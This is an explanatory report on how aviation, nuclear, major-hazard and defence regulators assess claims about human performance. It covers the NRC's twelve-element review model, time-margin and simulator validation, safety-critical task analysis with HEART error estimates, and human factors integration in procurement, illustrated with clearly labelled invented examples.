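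EASA summarised its human factors objectives in a paper for a conference in September 2026. The person must have "a clear and workable human role", with suitable training and defined responsibility. The system has to alert people when they need to act, and they must be able to override it and recover from a failure. EASA adds that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. Users also need information about the system's purpose, limitations, assumptions and outputs.

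These objectives overlap heavily with SESAR's tree. For example, override and recovery correspond closely to the claim about switching to manual working that the 2023 assessment left open. An AI tool makes that claim harder to test because a model trained on data can fail in ways its designers did not foresee, and a simulation includes only failures that someone thought of.

In 2026 EASA also released a proposed third issue of its concept paper for comment, which extends the guidance to Level 3. EASA describes it as the last concept paper planned under the current roadmap. The safety argument for a Level 3 system cannot rely on a person noticing a mistake if nobody is there to watch. If someone supervises the system remotely, the developer still has to show that this person would notice in time.

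## How do nuclear regulators test claims about control room crews?

US regulations require a nuclear plant's control room to reflect state-of-the-art human factors principles, a requirement that followed the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used to check this by examining the detailed design. In the early 1990s, companies began seeking approval for reactors whose control rooms they had not yet designed in detail, so the NRC needed another way to judge them.

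### Why the NRC reviews the design process

The companies were using a new licensing route in which the NRC certifies a standard design that utilities can build at different sites. A certificate lasts 15 years, and neither the designer nor the NRC can change the design in that time without new rulemaking. Control room technology changes much faster than that, so a designer has good reason to leave the design of the screens until later.

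The first edition of NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (July 1994) gives this missing detail as one of two reasons for reviewing the design process. The other is that many human factors problems arise early in a project. Designers had often automated whatever the technology could do reliably, without asking whether a person could work well in the resulting system. In a highly automated plant, carefully selected and trained operators might spend most of their time on monotonous monitoring, yet have to take over at once when the automation failed. An inspector who first sees the design when the screens are finished is too late to change how work is divided between the operators and the automation.

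For unfinished work, the NRC accepts an implementation plan that describes the method step by step. Under the current edition of NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (Revision 3, 2012), the plan should be detailed enough that different engineers following it would get consistent results. The certificate must also include inspections, tests and acceptance criteria to ensure that the applicant completes the work as planned. The applicant then submits a results summary report, and NRC staff may audit the underlying files at the applicant's offices.

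The NRC can thus certify a design before anyone has shown that a crew can operate it, but unlike an open claim in SESAR, the unfinished work becomes a condition of the approval.

### The twelve elements

The review model had ten elements in 1994. Revision 1 (2002) added design implementation and human performance monitoring, which extended the review to the plant as built and in operation. The model is guidance for NRC staff and has no legal force of its own, but they use its criteria to decide whether an applicant's human factors work is acceptable.

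| Element | What the applicant produces | What NRC staff check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Programme management | A plan for the human factors work and a description of the team | The team has the skills, authority and position to carry out the plan |
| 2. Operating experience review | A list of problems in earlier designs and the response to each | The new design avoids the problems and keeps what worked |
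| 3. Functional requirements analysis and function allocation | A list of what the plant must do to stay safe, divided between people and automation | The division makes use of human strengths and avoids human limitations |
| 4. Task analysis | A list of tasks, with the time, people, information and controls each needs | The analysis covers the important tasks in all operating conditions |
| 5. Staffing and qualifications | The number of staff and the qualifications they need | Both follow from the tasks and meet the regulations |
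| 6. Treatment of important human actions | A list of the actions that matter most to safety | The design makes errors in these actions unlikely and easy to detect and correct |
| 7. Human-system interface design | Alarms, displays and controls, with a style guide | A structured method links the design to the needs of the tasks |
| 8. Procedure development | Written procedures | They are accurate, complete, easy to use and validated |
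| 9. Training programme development | A training programme | It follows from an analysis of the knowledge and skills the jobs require |
| 10. Verification and validation | A finished design with test results | The design provides what the tasks need, follows human factors guidelines and lets crews run the plant safely |
| 11. Design implementation | The plant as built | It matches the design that passed the tests |
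| 12. Human performance monitoring | A programme for tracking performance in operation | The conclusions of the tests stay valid as time passes and the plant changes |

The order runs from the purpose of the plant down to the details of a screen. Suppose a reactor loses the main pumps that feed water to its steam generators, where the water carries away the reactor's heat. A backup pump should start automatically, but if it doesn't, the crew must start it.

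Under the first element, the human factors team must have the authority to hold up the delivery, installation or use of a product until someone resolves a problem with it. The independent reviewer in Eurocontrol's process has no such power. The team must also log each issue and track it until any harm to human performance falls to an acceptable level. In the operating experience review, the team would interview staff at similar plants about loss of feedwater and about failures of displays and automation.

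Function allocation determines whether the crew has this job. If someone had to act within seconds of the pumps stopping, the designers should probably automate the action, because people are unlikely to notice and respond that fast. They should give people the functions that need knowledge and judgement, and may also give them some other work to keep them alert and informed. The applicant must count watching the automation, noticing that it has failed and taking over as part of people's work. It must then consider all the functions assigned to people together, because duties that are reasonable separately may interfere with each other.

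Task analysis sets out what the crew needs to start the pump. It has to include detecting and responding to failed automation, a kind of task that the 2023 SESAR assessment did not test directly. The staffing analysis then checks that enough people are available, allowing for duties such as serving on the fire brigade that may take operators out of the control room.

The interface designers follow a style guide whose rules are precise enough to check by eye, such as "Priority 1 alarms are shown in red". NRC staff review procedures and training under a separate chapter of their general review plan, so even in this model some of the argument about people is elsewhere in the application.

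### How the NRC identifies important human actions

A control room crew performs too many actions for a regulator to examine each one closely. The NRC therefore asks applicants to identify the most important ones and give them special attention in the design, procedures, training and tests.

Some of the human actions chosen for testing come from the plant's probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often different combinations of equipment failure and human error would lead to an accident. Analysts can compare items in this model by changing one at a time. Risk achievement worth is the total risk if an item always fails, divided by the current risk. Risk reduction worth is the current risk divided by the risk if the item never fails. The NRC mentions both measures as ways to select the most important systems for testing, and the same calculations work for human actions.

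Suppose the model predicts five cases of core damage per million years of operation. In that time, the crew has to start the backup pump 100 times and fails 1% of the time, which accounts for one of the five cases. If the crew always failed, there would be 104 cases, so the risk achievement worth is about 21. A second action is needed only twice in a million years, but the crew fails half the time. This also accounts for one case, but if the crew always failed, the total would rise only to six, so the risk achievement worth is 1.2.

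If the crew performed either action perfectly, the total would fall from five to four, so both actions have a risk reduction worth of 1.25. But the plant depends much more on the crew continuing to do the first one well, and a list based on risk reduction alone would not show this difference.

The ranking is only as accurate as the estimated error rates, but the NRC also identifies important actions in a way that does not depend on them. Applicants must analyse a prescribed set of accidents, and the analysis sometimes relies on the crew taking a particular action. Any such action counts as important, even if the risk model ranks it low. The same applies to actions that would compensate for a fault that disables several digital control systems at once. O'Hara, Higgins and Fleger (2012) explain in *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model (NUREG-0711) Revision 3* that this element of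 the review previously covered only human reliability analysis, and that the third revision broadened it to include these actions.

When a licensed plant wants to change a human action, the NRC rates the action as high, medium or low risk. It reviews high-risk actions in the most detail.

### Comparing the time available with the time required

For each important action, the applicant has to show that the time the crew needs, plus a margin, does not exceed the time available. The time available comes from an analysis of how the plant would behave in the accident. The time needed comes from a documented sequence of steps and includes the time to work out what is wrong and choose a response.

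Suppose the invented plant has 30 minutes to restore feedwater before the fuel is at risk.

| Step | Estimated minutes |
|---|---|
| Notice and acknowledge the alarm | 1 |
| Diagnose the fault and select the procedure | 6 |
| Check the positions of the valves | 3 |
| Send a worker to open one valve by hand | 8 |
| Start the pump and confirm the flow | 2 |
| Total | 20 |

The action takes 25 minutes, including a five-minute margin, and passes. But the NRC requires the analysis to use only alarms, displays and controls that would work in that accident, and to include the time to call in any extra staff. If the valve is in a contaminated room, the worker may need four minutes to put on protective clothing. If nobody suitable is on the night shift, calling someone in might take another six. The action then takes 35 minutes with the margin and fails. A motor that lets the crew open the valve from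 the control room would remove the 18 minutes of work outside it, cutting the total to 17 minutes with the margin.

Applicants can estimate the times from interviews, operating records, computer models of human behaviour, mock-ups or expert panels. These methods could produce quite different answers, especially for diagnosis, a mental step that may take one crew two minutes and another fifteen. The NRC asks applicants to reduce bias in expert estimates and assess the uncertainty, but leaves them to propose and justify the margin.

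The NRC faced the same difficulty in its 2009 draft guidance on crediting manual actions when digital controls fail. The draft drew 12 comments from one industry body and the NRC's own advisory committee on reactor safety, and some asked for more guidance on uncertainty in the two times (NRC, 2014). The guidance is now part of chapter 18 of the NRC's *Standard Review Plan for the Review of Safety Analysis Reports*.

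An earlier edition of the American Nuclear Society's standard on response times took a simpler approach. According to GlobalSpec, it specified minimum intervals that a plant's design had to allow before its safety analysis could credit an operator's action. This stopped designers from relying on optimistic estimates of how fast people work. The intervals were only for design and safety analysis, and the standard warned against using them to predict how long operators would take.

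### Integrated system validation

The estimates above are made on paper, whereas integrated system validation uses a simulator of the whole control room. The applicant puts crews in the simulator and tests whether people, equipment, software and procedures together can keep the plant safe.

Two checks should normally come first. The first compares the controls and displays with the list of what each task needs. A missing item counts as a fault, and so does a display that serves no task, because clutter can distract the crew. The second compares the design with human factors guidelines. The 1994 edition of the NRC review model explains why neither check is enough. Guidelines for software were vaguer and less well tested than those for switches and dials, and the most important features of a computer system, such as how it combines data before displaying them, are often invisible to a reviewer.

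#### Choosing the scenarios

A crew cannot practise every accident in a simulator, so the applicant has to select a sample of scenarios. The sample must cover normal operation, failures of controls and displays, and accidents. It must include all the important human actions, tasks that caused trouble at earlier plants, and situations where the crew must monitor automation that matters to safety. The applicant should also include conditions that make people perform worse, such as a sudden burst of alarms after a quiet period or, as far as possible, fatigue and poor lighting. Some scenarios should provoke errors to test whether the crew can recover.

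Test scenarios should include some that crews cannot solve by following written procedures alone. The NRC describes a broken tube in a steam generator, which lets radioactive water from the reactor leak into the clean water on the other side. Operators would normally recognise this from the radiation monitors. If those have failed too, the crew sees only slight changes in pressure and water level, which could have other causes. The procedures may help them treat the symptoms, but they have to understand how the plant works to identify the leak.

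The NRC also warns applicants against choosing too many scenarios that will probably end well, are easy to run or resemble textbook accidents. The rule is useful because an applicant has an incentive to choose tests it expects to pass.

For each scenario, the applicant specifies the starting state of the plant, the failures and when they occur, the number of staff, the data to collect and when to stop. Test staff play the people the crew would phone, and they answer from a script so that no crew gets more help than another. If a task takes someone outside the control room, the scenario has to allow realistic time for protective clothing and access.

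#### Passing and failing

An applicant that submits a plan in advance must include the detailed scenarios, the performance measures and the acceptance criteria. NRC staff can then object to a weak test before it takes place, and the applicant has more difficulty relaxing a criterion after seeing the results. The staff may also watch the trials.

In the invented example, one criterion could be that every crew restores feedwater within 30 minutes. Applicants may also measure workload and situation awareness, but a good score on either could not make up for a crew that restored feedwater too late.

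When performance misses a criterion, the applicant records a "human engineering discrepancy". The applicant assesses how important the discrepancy is and decides whether to correct it. If so, it designs a solution and verifies that the solution is in place. NRC staff then review these decisions, so a failure doesn't automatically end the application. If two crews were late because they overlooked the valve, the applicant might move its indicator or install the motor. The obvious next step would be to run the scenario again, preferably with crews who have not seen it, since the original crews now know about the valve.

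#### What a pass can prove

Validation is much closer to real work than a review of documents, but it usually involves too few people to show that failures are rare. If one crew in four would fail to restore feedwater in time, three crews chosen at random would still all succeed 42% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, the applicant would need 59 independent runs without a failure. The applicant would need about 300 to support the error rate of one in 100 used in the invented risk model.

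Simulator tests are good at exposing serious flaws in a design, but they can't confirm the small error probabilities in a risk assessment. Crews also know they are in a test and probably expect something to go wrong, so they may be more alert than on an ordinary night shift.

O'Hara and his co-authors, who helped to write the review model, acknowledged in 2012 that its validation methods needed improvement. They listed several unanswered questions, including how to find a representative sample of operators, how to set acceptance criteria and how the performance measures relate to safety. An applicant's answers to these basic questions largely determine how much weight a pass deserves.

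### The British approach

In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects the safety case to identify each claim that relies on a human action and to give evidence that people can perform that action. A British inspector can start from a claim and follow it to its evidence, whereas an American reviewer works through a set list of topics.

For the invented plant, the claim might be that the smallest permitted crew will restore feedwater within 30 minutes of losing the main pumps. The safety case would have to explain which faults make the action necessary, how the crew would recognise them, what could delay or mislead the crew, and why the evidence is good enough. An American application would contain much of the same evidence, spread across task analysis, staffing, important human actions, interface design and validation.

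EDF Energy's published safety report for the UK EPR, a large pressurised water reactor, includes a process for using task analysis to substantiate safety claims that depend on human actions. The process covers actions before and after a fault. For example, a maintenance worker could leave the backup pump's valve closed before a fault, and nobody would notice until the pump was needed. The update that introduced this process also added misdiagnosis, in which a crew responds to the wrong fault, and violations, in which people knowingly break the rules. A time comparison that assumes the crew picks the right procedure would not account for either.

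GE Vernova's preliminary safety report for the BWRX-300, a small boiling water reactor under assessment in Britain, splits human actions between chapters. The safety analysis chapters cover the important ones, which are those credited in the accident analysis, the probabilistic risk analysis or the severe accident analysis. A separate human factors chapter covers everything else that people do with the plant. The report sets out claims and arguments but leaves the detailed analysis of the important actions for later, because the design is still developing. British regulators therefore face the same problem as the NRC did in the 1990s, and a well-organised set of claims at this stage shows what the company intends to prove.

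Each approach can miss something. A fixed list stops an applicant from skipping staffing or training, but the applicant could complete all twelve elements without stating clearly which actions the plant depends on. The NRC's treatment of important human actions reduces that risk. The British approach directs effort to the actions that support the safety argument, but it can miss an action that nobody recognises as a claim, such as a routine check that keeps the backup pump working, because nobody will look for evidence about it.

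### Scaled reviews and a delayed revision

The full review is demanding, and a small reactor whose crew has few safety tasks may not need all of it. NRC (2016) still expects an application for an ordinary operating licence to address all twelve elements, but reviewers can use fewer for a change to an existing plant.

The NRC has also developed Part 53, a licensing framework meant for any reactor technology. Interim staff guidance filed with NRC's *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* directs reviewers to the parts of a plant's design and operation that matter most to risk or safety and are likely to make necessary human actions difficult. This is a sensible use of limited staff, but reviewers may not look closely at anything left out, so more depends on the early judgement about which actions matter. That judgement is also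 harder to make for a new type of reactor with little operating experience.

The general review model has changed more slowly. In 2012 O'Hara and colleagues tentatively expected a fourth revision in 2013, with more guidance on small reactors, mental tasks, failures of digital controls and the open questions about validation. The NRC's web page for the *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model (NUREG-0711)*, last updated in April 2025, lists no edition after Revision 3.

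Some of the planned guidance concerned operators who mainly supervise. O'Hara and colleagues expected that crews at advanced plants might monitor several reactors at once, with more automation and "intelligent agents" (software that takes on part of the work). They thought validation would be especially important there. To check for automation bias, a test would have to include cases in which the software gives a plausible but wrong diagnosis.

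## How do major hazard sites analyse safety-critical tasks?

Oil platforms and chemical plants depend on many jobs outside the control room, such as testing a valve, connecting a hose or opening a pipe for repair. Companies could not rehearse them all in a simulator, so they list the tasks that could lead to a major accident, break the most important ones into steps, and look for ways each step could go wrong. In Britain this is usually called safety-critical task analysis.

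### What British law and regulators require

The offshore Safety Case Regulations of 2015 require a company to demonstrate that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident and has evaluated the risks. In *The Offshore Management of Human Factors Inspection Guide* (2021), HSE interprets this to mean that the evaluation should include an analysis of critical tasks and of anything that could stop people from performing them reliably. A safety case for dismantling a platform must also allow for newcomers who don't know the platform's safety rules.

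HSE's assessment principles for offshore safety cases are more direct. Principle 8 treats people as both a key element in safe operation and a possible cause of major accidents. Under this principle, companies should analyse critical tasks in a depth that matches the consequences of failure. Under Principle 10, they should keep risks under review as knowledge advances, including knowledge of human factors. Under Principle 13, they must consider human factors when deciding what is reasonably practicable.

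HSE's sample inspection starts onshore, where the inspector goes through one or two critical tasks, and their procedures and training standards, with the company's technical staff. Offshore, the inspector has workers walk through one or two tasks on the spot. This is a good way to catch an analysis that doesn't match the work, but it covers very few tasks.

Onshore, the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) Regulations 2015 implement the EU's Seveso directive. A company must take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences, and "upper-tier" sites must also submit a safety report. *Human Factors in Major Accident Hazard Regulation and Guidance* (2026), a comparison of six jurisdictions by the consultancy Human Reliability, points out that the directive covers staffing, training and procedures but doesn't mention human factors by name.

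The COMAH Competent Authority (HSE or the nuclear regulator, acting with an environment agency) published an inspection guide, *Inspecting Human Factors at COMAH Establishments*, in 2016. The guide said that a site that relies on people to prevent an accident should address human factors with "the same rigour as technical and engineering measures". It covered six topics: human performance, process design, critical communications, procedures, competence and organisational factors.

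HSE released a new edition of the guide in December 2023 with a revised "roadmap", a diagram of how the parts of human factors management fit together, according to Human Reliability's *Navigating the Human Factors Roadmap*. The guide still groups its expectations into six topics, whereas the offshore guide has eleven.

A site writes a single safety report, but HSE's assessors review its argument about people against a separate set of human factors criteria. HSE's *Competent Authority procedures and delivery guides* lists these criteria beside those for process safety, mechanical engineering and emergency response.

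### From accident scenarios to a list of tasks

The Energy Institute, the professional body for the British energy industry, sets out the method in eight steps in its *Guidance on human factors safety critical task analysis* (2020). HSE divides the work into seven steps, as does UKOPA's *Safety Critical Task Analysis* (2025) for pipeline companies, but the content is much the same.

The analysis starts with the site's major accident scenarios. The Energy Institute's example is a depot that stores liquefied petroleum gas (LPG), where the scenarios include a burst hose at the tanker bay, a failed pipe and an overfilled storage vessel. The critical tasks are those that can affect such accidents, and they include emergency tasks, such as fighting a fire or launching a lifeboat, as well as routine work. The analysis excludes tasks where the worst outcome is an injury such as a trapped finger,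 and the site should manage those tasks in other ways.

Analysts look for safety-critical tasks in the site's existing risk studies. One common source is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team goes through the plant's design and asks what would happen if, for example, there were no flow or too much. Analysts also read procedures, maintenance schedules and accident investigations, and talk to staff.

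HSE warns against relying on procedures alone to identify critical tasks, because some have none. Practitioners told the Energy Institute that people often overlook maintenance, inspection and testing for this reason, especially when specialist contractors do the work. Yet these tasks can leave hidden faults. For example, to test a level trip, the device that stops the flow when a vessel is full, a technician must bypass it. If the technician forgets to remove the bypass, the trip won't stop the flow, and the fault may go unnoticed until the vessel overfills.

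Analysts can also easily define a task too narrowly or too broadly. "Open valve" may be the last action before a leak, but it leaves out going to the correct tank and checking its level. "Draining operation" could cover several jobs with different steps. The Energy Institute suggests something in between, such as "draining an LPG tank".

A large site may find more critical tasks than it can analyse at once, so it ranks them. HSE mentions complexity, frequency and the consequences of failure as possible criteria. Human Reliability adds the strength of existing engineering controls and how far the task relies on people. For example, a hypothetical LPG depot might score each task from one to three on each criterion.

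| Task | Severity | Reliance on people | Complexity | Frequency | Weakness of engineering controls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unload LPG from a road tanker into storage | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| Test the level trip on a storage vessel | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| Take a sample of LPG | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Test the firewater pump | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 |

The depot decides to start with tasks that score 12 or more, which is an arbitrary cut-off. The frequency score can mislead because people have more chances to make a mistake in a daily task but get out of practice at a rare one. The level trip test gets only one point for frequency, although a mistake in it could leave the vessel unprotected for months. A team that looked only at totals could easily rank such a task too low.

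### Unloading a road tanker, step by step

The analysts first break the task down, usually by hierarchical task analysis. They put the goal at the top and divide it into smaller goals until they reach single actions, such as reading a gauge. They then add "plans" that specify the order of the steps and the conditions for doing them. NOPSEMA's *Critical task analysis* (2026), a paper by the Australian offshore regulator, gives several types of plan, including simple sequences, steps to repeat until something happens, and branches that depend on what the worker finds. For the tanker, a plain list of steps would probably leave out the branch "if the load is larger than the free space in the vessel, stop and call the supervisor".

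The next step is a walk-through, in which someone who regularly unloads tankers goes through the task at the tanker bay and explains each step to the analyst. This shows where the written procedure differs from how the work is done. At the invented depot, the procedure requires the worker to read the gauge on the vessel. But the gauge is up a ladder and unlit, so on night shifts the worker phones the control room for the level and may be given a reading taken an hour earlier.

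The team then uses a standard list of prompts, such as "not done", "done too late" or "done on the wrong equipment", to ask how each step could fail. It also asks whether anyone could catch the mistake in time, and which performance influencing factors apply, meaning conditions such as time pressure, poor labelling or fatigue that make error more likely. The Energy Institute's version of this task includes going to the unloading point, determining the free space, connecting the earth lead and opening the tanker valve carefully. The other steps and details in the table are invented.

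| Step | Possible failure | Performance influencing factor | Improved control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the unloading point | Chooses the butane vessel for a load of propane | Faded labels on similar connections | Couplings that fit only one product |
| Determine the free space in the vessel | Uses an old reading and starts a load that will not fit | Gauge unlit and hard to reach, driver in a hurry | A second, independent level trip that closes the inlet valve |
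| Connect the earth lead | Forgets it, so static electricity could cause a spark | Routine step with no visible effect | An interlock that keeps the pump off until the lead is connected |
| Open the tanker valve slowly | Opens it too fast and strains the hose | Stiff valve | A valve that limits the flow |
| Disconnect the hose and release the tanker | Driver leaves with the hose attached | Interruption near the end of the job | An interlock that holds the brakes on until the hose is back in place |

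Some failures are deliberate. The COMAH regulators expect sites to recognise that experienced, well-motivated staff sometimes don't follow procedures. A driver who knows the earth lead is necessary may still not connect it when three other tankers are waiting, and reminding the driver what it is for would make little difference.

NOPSEMA applies the same approach to a six-monthly crane service. A technician replacing an engine mount might put the worn one back, set the torque wrench wrongly or leave a bolt loose. The paper sorts these errors into slips, memory lapses and mistakes in applying a rule. The type matters because a photograph of the correct set-up may help a technician who forgets a part, but not one who confidently applies the wrong rule.

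In both countries, the team then judges whether the existing controls are enough. For each significant failure, HSE expects the team to work down the hierarchy of control, which starts with removing the hazard or the task and ends with measures such as procedures and training. The depot could eliminate tanker deliveries by building a pipeline, but the cost for a small depot would probably be grossly disproportionate to the risk. The next best choice for overfilling is the second level trip, which works even if the worker is tired or has the wrong reading. A light and a gauge at ground level would also help and are cheap. Retraining should come last, because the worker already knows how to read the gauge.

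A new control can also create a new critical task. Someone has to test the second trip, and if the same technician tests both trips on the same day and accidentally leaves both bypassed, the vessel is unprotected again. The depot could have different people test them in different weeks.

Finally, the team records its findings, assigns the actions and sets a date or trigger for review. HSE lists an incident, a change to the plant and worn equipment as examples of triggers. The depot can use the record in its safety report to explain why it is acceptable to rely on people wherever it still does.

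Like Eurocontrol's process, the analysis doesn't measure how often people make mistakes. Even a flawless walk-through in front of an observer is weak evidence of how well people will do the task at night, in bad weather, with tankers queuing.

### Should analysts put a number on human error?

HSE expects a qualitative analysis, which describes what could go wrong and why without estimating how often. A company that uses error probabilities should base them on a qualitative analysis, adjust them for local conditions and account for their uncertainty. Brazil's oil regulator, by contrast, promotes quantified methods in its guidance. Human Reliability names several, including HEART (Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique).

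In HEART, an analyst chooses the general type of task that best matches the one in question. Each type has a nominal error probability, which applies under good conditions. The analyst then picks the adverse conditions that are present. Each has an effect, which is the most it could multiply the error rate, and the analyst judges what proportion of that effect applies, from zero to one. The formula is:

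*Error probability = nominal probability × [(effect − 1) × assessed proportion + 1]*

The formula has one bracket for each adverse condition. Suppose the nominal probability of misjudging the free space in the vessel is 0.003. Shortage of time has an effect of 11, and the analyst thinks a fifth of it applies, so the bracket is (10 × 0.2) + 1 = 3. Lack of an independent check has an effect of 3, and half of it applies, so its bracket is (2 × 0.5) + 1 = 2. The adjusted probability is 0.003 × 3 × 2 = 0.018, or about one delivery in 56.

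Suppose the depot receives 200 deliveries a year and every such error would overfill the vessel unless the existing level trip stops the flow. If the trip fails once in every 100 times it is needed, the depot can expect an overfill about once every 28 years.

#### The case against error probabilities

According to the Energy Institute, quantifying human error can take a lot of effort, and it is difficult to account for deliberate rule-breaking. The results are often very uncertain, partly because there is little relevant data.

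The result of the depot's calculation depends heavily on the analyst's judgement. A second analyst assessing the same tanker bay might think that 60% of the effect of time pressure applies, and all of the effect of having no independent check. The brackets then become 7 and 3, the error probability rises to 0.063, and the expected interval between overfills drops from 28 years to eight.

The formula can also produce impossible error probabilities. For example, a nominal probability of 0.1 and one fully present condition with an effect of 11 give an error probability of 1.1. Analysts can cap the answer at one, but the flaw shows that the multipliers are rough approximations and not measured properties of human behaviour.

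#### The reply

The Energy Institute accepts that numerical estimates can sometimes help, for example when the wider risk assessment uses quantitative criteria. If the depot's assessment includes a probability for the level trip but none for the worker, it still relies on an assumption about how often the worker makes a mistake. An explicit estimate at least lets a reviewer challenge that assumption.

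The institute also finds numbers useful for deciding whether a manual or an automated system is safer, since that depends on their relative failure rates. The depot faces a similar choice. It could remove the time pressure and add an independent check, or leave the working conditions unchanged and install the second level trip, which also fails once in every 100 demands.

| Option | Years between overfills, first analyst | Years between overfills, second analyst |
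|---|---|---|
| No change | 28 | 8 |
| No time pressure, and an independent check | 167 | 167 |
| Second level trip | 2,800 | 790 |

The analysts disagree by a factor of 3.5 about the present risk, but both find that the second trip reduces it most. This conclusion depends on the two trips failing independently, which is less certain if the same technician maintains them.

The depot can also check the estimate against its 200 real deliveries a year, whereas the nuclear plant described earlier would need hundreds of simulator runs to confirm a small error rate. At an error rate of 0.018, the depot should see three or four misjudged readings a year. If supervisors find 15, the estimate is too low. If they find none, the rate may be lower than estimated, or people may not be reporting their mistakes.

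HSE's preference for qualitative analysis seems right for most tasks on a site like this one. The most useful finding at the depot was the unlit gauge, which the team discovered by watching a worker, and they didn't need a probability to justify fixing it. Numbers are more useful for choosing between expensive options, provided the choice doesn't change when the analysts vary their assumptions.

### What inspectors and companies report

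COMAH regulators inspected sites' competence management between 2012 and 2015, because an earlier review of leaks had identified it as a priority. They then analysed incidents up to 2014 that had started with human or safety management failures. Poor competence management was a less frequent cause than many others, including poor procedures, inadequate risk assessment, badly designed plant and poor communication at shift handover. This supports looking at the task as well as the worker's qualifications. The analysis covered only incidents that the regulators had already attributed to human or safety management failures, so it doesn't show what share of all accidents those failures cause.

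The regulators also found that many sites lacked the human factors expertise to do this work, and their 2016 guide described this as a significant barrier. A site may hire consultants, but it needs someone who can judge the quality of their work. In the guide, the regulators told inspectors that a site was unlikely to earn a high rating until it included maintenance, inspection and testing in its analyses.

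The analyses are also resource-intensive and slow, especially at COMAH sites, according to Human Reliability's *Human Factors GATEWAY Approach*, which offers a way to apply the lessons from one task to similar ones. The consultancy sells this service, but its complaint is credible, and the 2016 guide allowed sites to analyse a representative set of critical tasks instead of every one. A safety report may therefore depend partly on the assumption that the remaining tasks are similar to those analysed. This is reasonable for two identical tanker bays, but less so if one is older or has different staff.

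Most of the evidence of benefits comes from people who promote the method. The Chemical Industries Association tells sites to expect less downtime, fewer incidents and better operational performance if they fully embed human factors. The Energy Institute mentions reports of improved safety and lower losses after its first edition in 2011, but gives no figures. It also says the analysis helps staff distinguish the barriers that would stop an accident from activities that only support those barriers. Managers could well find this useful, though it is hard to measure. Users of the first edition wanted more help identifying critical tasks, so the second edition concentrates on that step.

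NOPSEMA's paper of January 2026 suggests that practice in Australia is still uneven. The regulator thinks the offshore industry could improve how it identifies and controls the risk of error, but doesn't estimate how many companies fall short. It objects to the common claim that human error causes 70% to 100% of incidents, because such figures encourage managers to retrain or discipline individuals and ignore the working conditions behind the error. It models error as something that can defeat a barrier, so the analysis should concentrate on barriers that depend on people.

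NOPSEMA doesn't prescribe a method and presents its crane example only as an illustration. It recommends that companies new to critical task analysis try it on a single task, and plan the trial with the workers and managers the change will affect.

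## How does defence procurement build people into requirements?

An army usually has to operate new equipment with the people it already has. If a vehicle needs more crew or more skill than planned, the army may discover this only after signing the contract, when changing the design is slow and expensive. Defence ministries therefore try to specify, before a supplier starts building the equipment, what people must be able to do with it.

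This work is called human factors integration in Britain and human systems integration in the United States. Schwartz, Handley and colleagues describe it in *Human Systems Integration* as a management and technical discipline that covers people in a system's design, testing, production, use and disposal.

### Origins and current rules

The US Army began its MANPRINT ("manpower and personnel integration") programme in the 1980s. MANPRINT made the number of soldiers, their abilities and their training part of the design decision, instead of problems to solve after delivery. Britain adopted the idea and introduced the term "human factors integration" in 1993. British defence researchers also took it to civil aviation. *Human Factors Integration in Future ATM Systems* (Kelly, Enterkin and Goillau, 2000) described 39 methods for Eurocontrol, which issued its Human Factors Case four years later.

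Both countries divide the subject into domains. Britain has five, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 912 Human Factors Integration for Defence Systems* (2024), and the United States has seven, according to the Department of War's *Human Systems Integration*. (The Department of War is the current name of the US Department of Defense.)

| Concern | British domain | American domain |
|---|---|---|
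| Number of people | Personnel | Manpower |
| Their abilities and characteristics | Personnel | Personnel |
| Knowledge and skills | Training | Training |
| Design of equipment and workspaces | Human factors engineering | Human factors engineering |
| Accidents and ill health | System safety and health hazards | Safety and occupational health |
| Living conditions | Part of human factors engineering | Habitability |
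| Protection from attack | No separate domain | Force protection and survivability |
| Organisation and ways of working | Organisational and social | No separate domain |

The domains affect each other. More automation, for example, may change the number of people a system needs and what they have to learn.

JSP 912, the UK Ministry of Defence's policy on human factors integration, is mandatory for all British defence acquisition projects. Version 3.0, dated March 2024, was still the latest version on the policy's web page, *Human Factors Integration in defence systems (JSP 912)* (2014), in April 2026. A companion standard, the ministry's *Human Factors Integration for Defence Systems* (2021), also known as Defence Standard 00-251, contains generic requirements that project teams adapt for contracts.

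The main American document on human systems integration is Instruction 5000.95 of April 2022, which the Department of War still cited in May 2026. DeLuca quotes section 902 of Public Law 116-92, which requires the Secretary of Defense to coordinate human systems integration throughout acquisition programmes. SAE International's *SAE6906A Standard Practice for Human Systems Integration* (2023) sets out what contractors have to do.

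Under the former American joint requirements manual, the analysis behind a requirement was supposed to address human systems integration, according to a Department of Defense summary (2023). The Joint Force Requirements Process has since replaced the system that the manual described (Defense Acquisition Magazine, 2026), so older guides that cite the manual are out of date on this point.

### From early analysis to the contract

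Suppose an army wants a vehicle that drives itself between a supply depot and forward positions. A soldier at the depot watches its camera feed and can press a button to stop it. The example and its numbers are invented, but the steps follow British policy.

The UK Ministry of Defence requires at least an early human factors analysis for every programme. The analysts start with accident records, lessons from similar equipment and feedback from the units that use it. They look for good features to keep as well as problems to avoid. Workshop participants then go through the domains, rate the probability and impact of each risk, and propose a response. For the supply vehicle, they might find that the operator's attention will drift after an hour of uneventful driving, or that the unit has nobody to spare for the night shift.

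The project team also writes a target audience description, a detailed account of the people who will operate, maintain and support the system. It covers their physical and mental characteristics, how the army selects and trains them, and the organisation they belong to. For example, if the army accepts logistics soldiers with poor colour vision, their vehicle's warnings can't depend on them telling red from green.

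The findings go into a register of risks, assumptions, issues, dependencies and opportunities. Each entry has an owner, a priority, a mitigation and a status. One assumption for the supply vehicle might be that each operator supervises a single vehicle. During design and testing, only a working group that includes the ministry, the supplier and users may close an entry, and it needs evidence to do so. This is stricter than in SESAR, where assessors could close an issue because they saw no need for more work.

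A human factors integration plan sets out who will do what work and when. The ministry writes its own plan, and each bidder must submit another, along with a statement of how far it complies with each human factors requirement. The ministry can ask an independent specialist to check whether the proposed design could achieve what the bidder promises. When the ministry approves the winning bidder's plan, it accepts only the proposed process and does not judge the vehicle.

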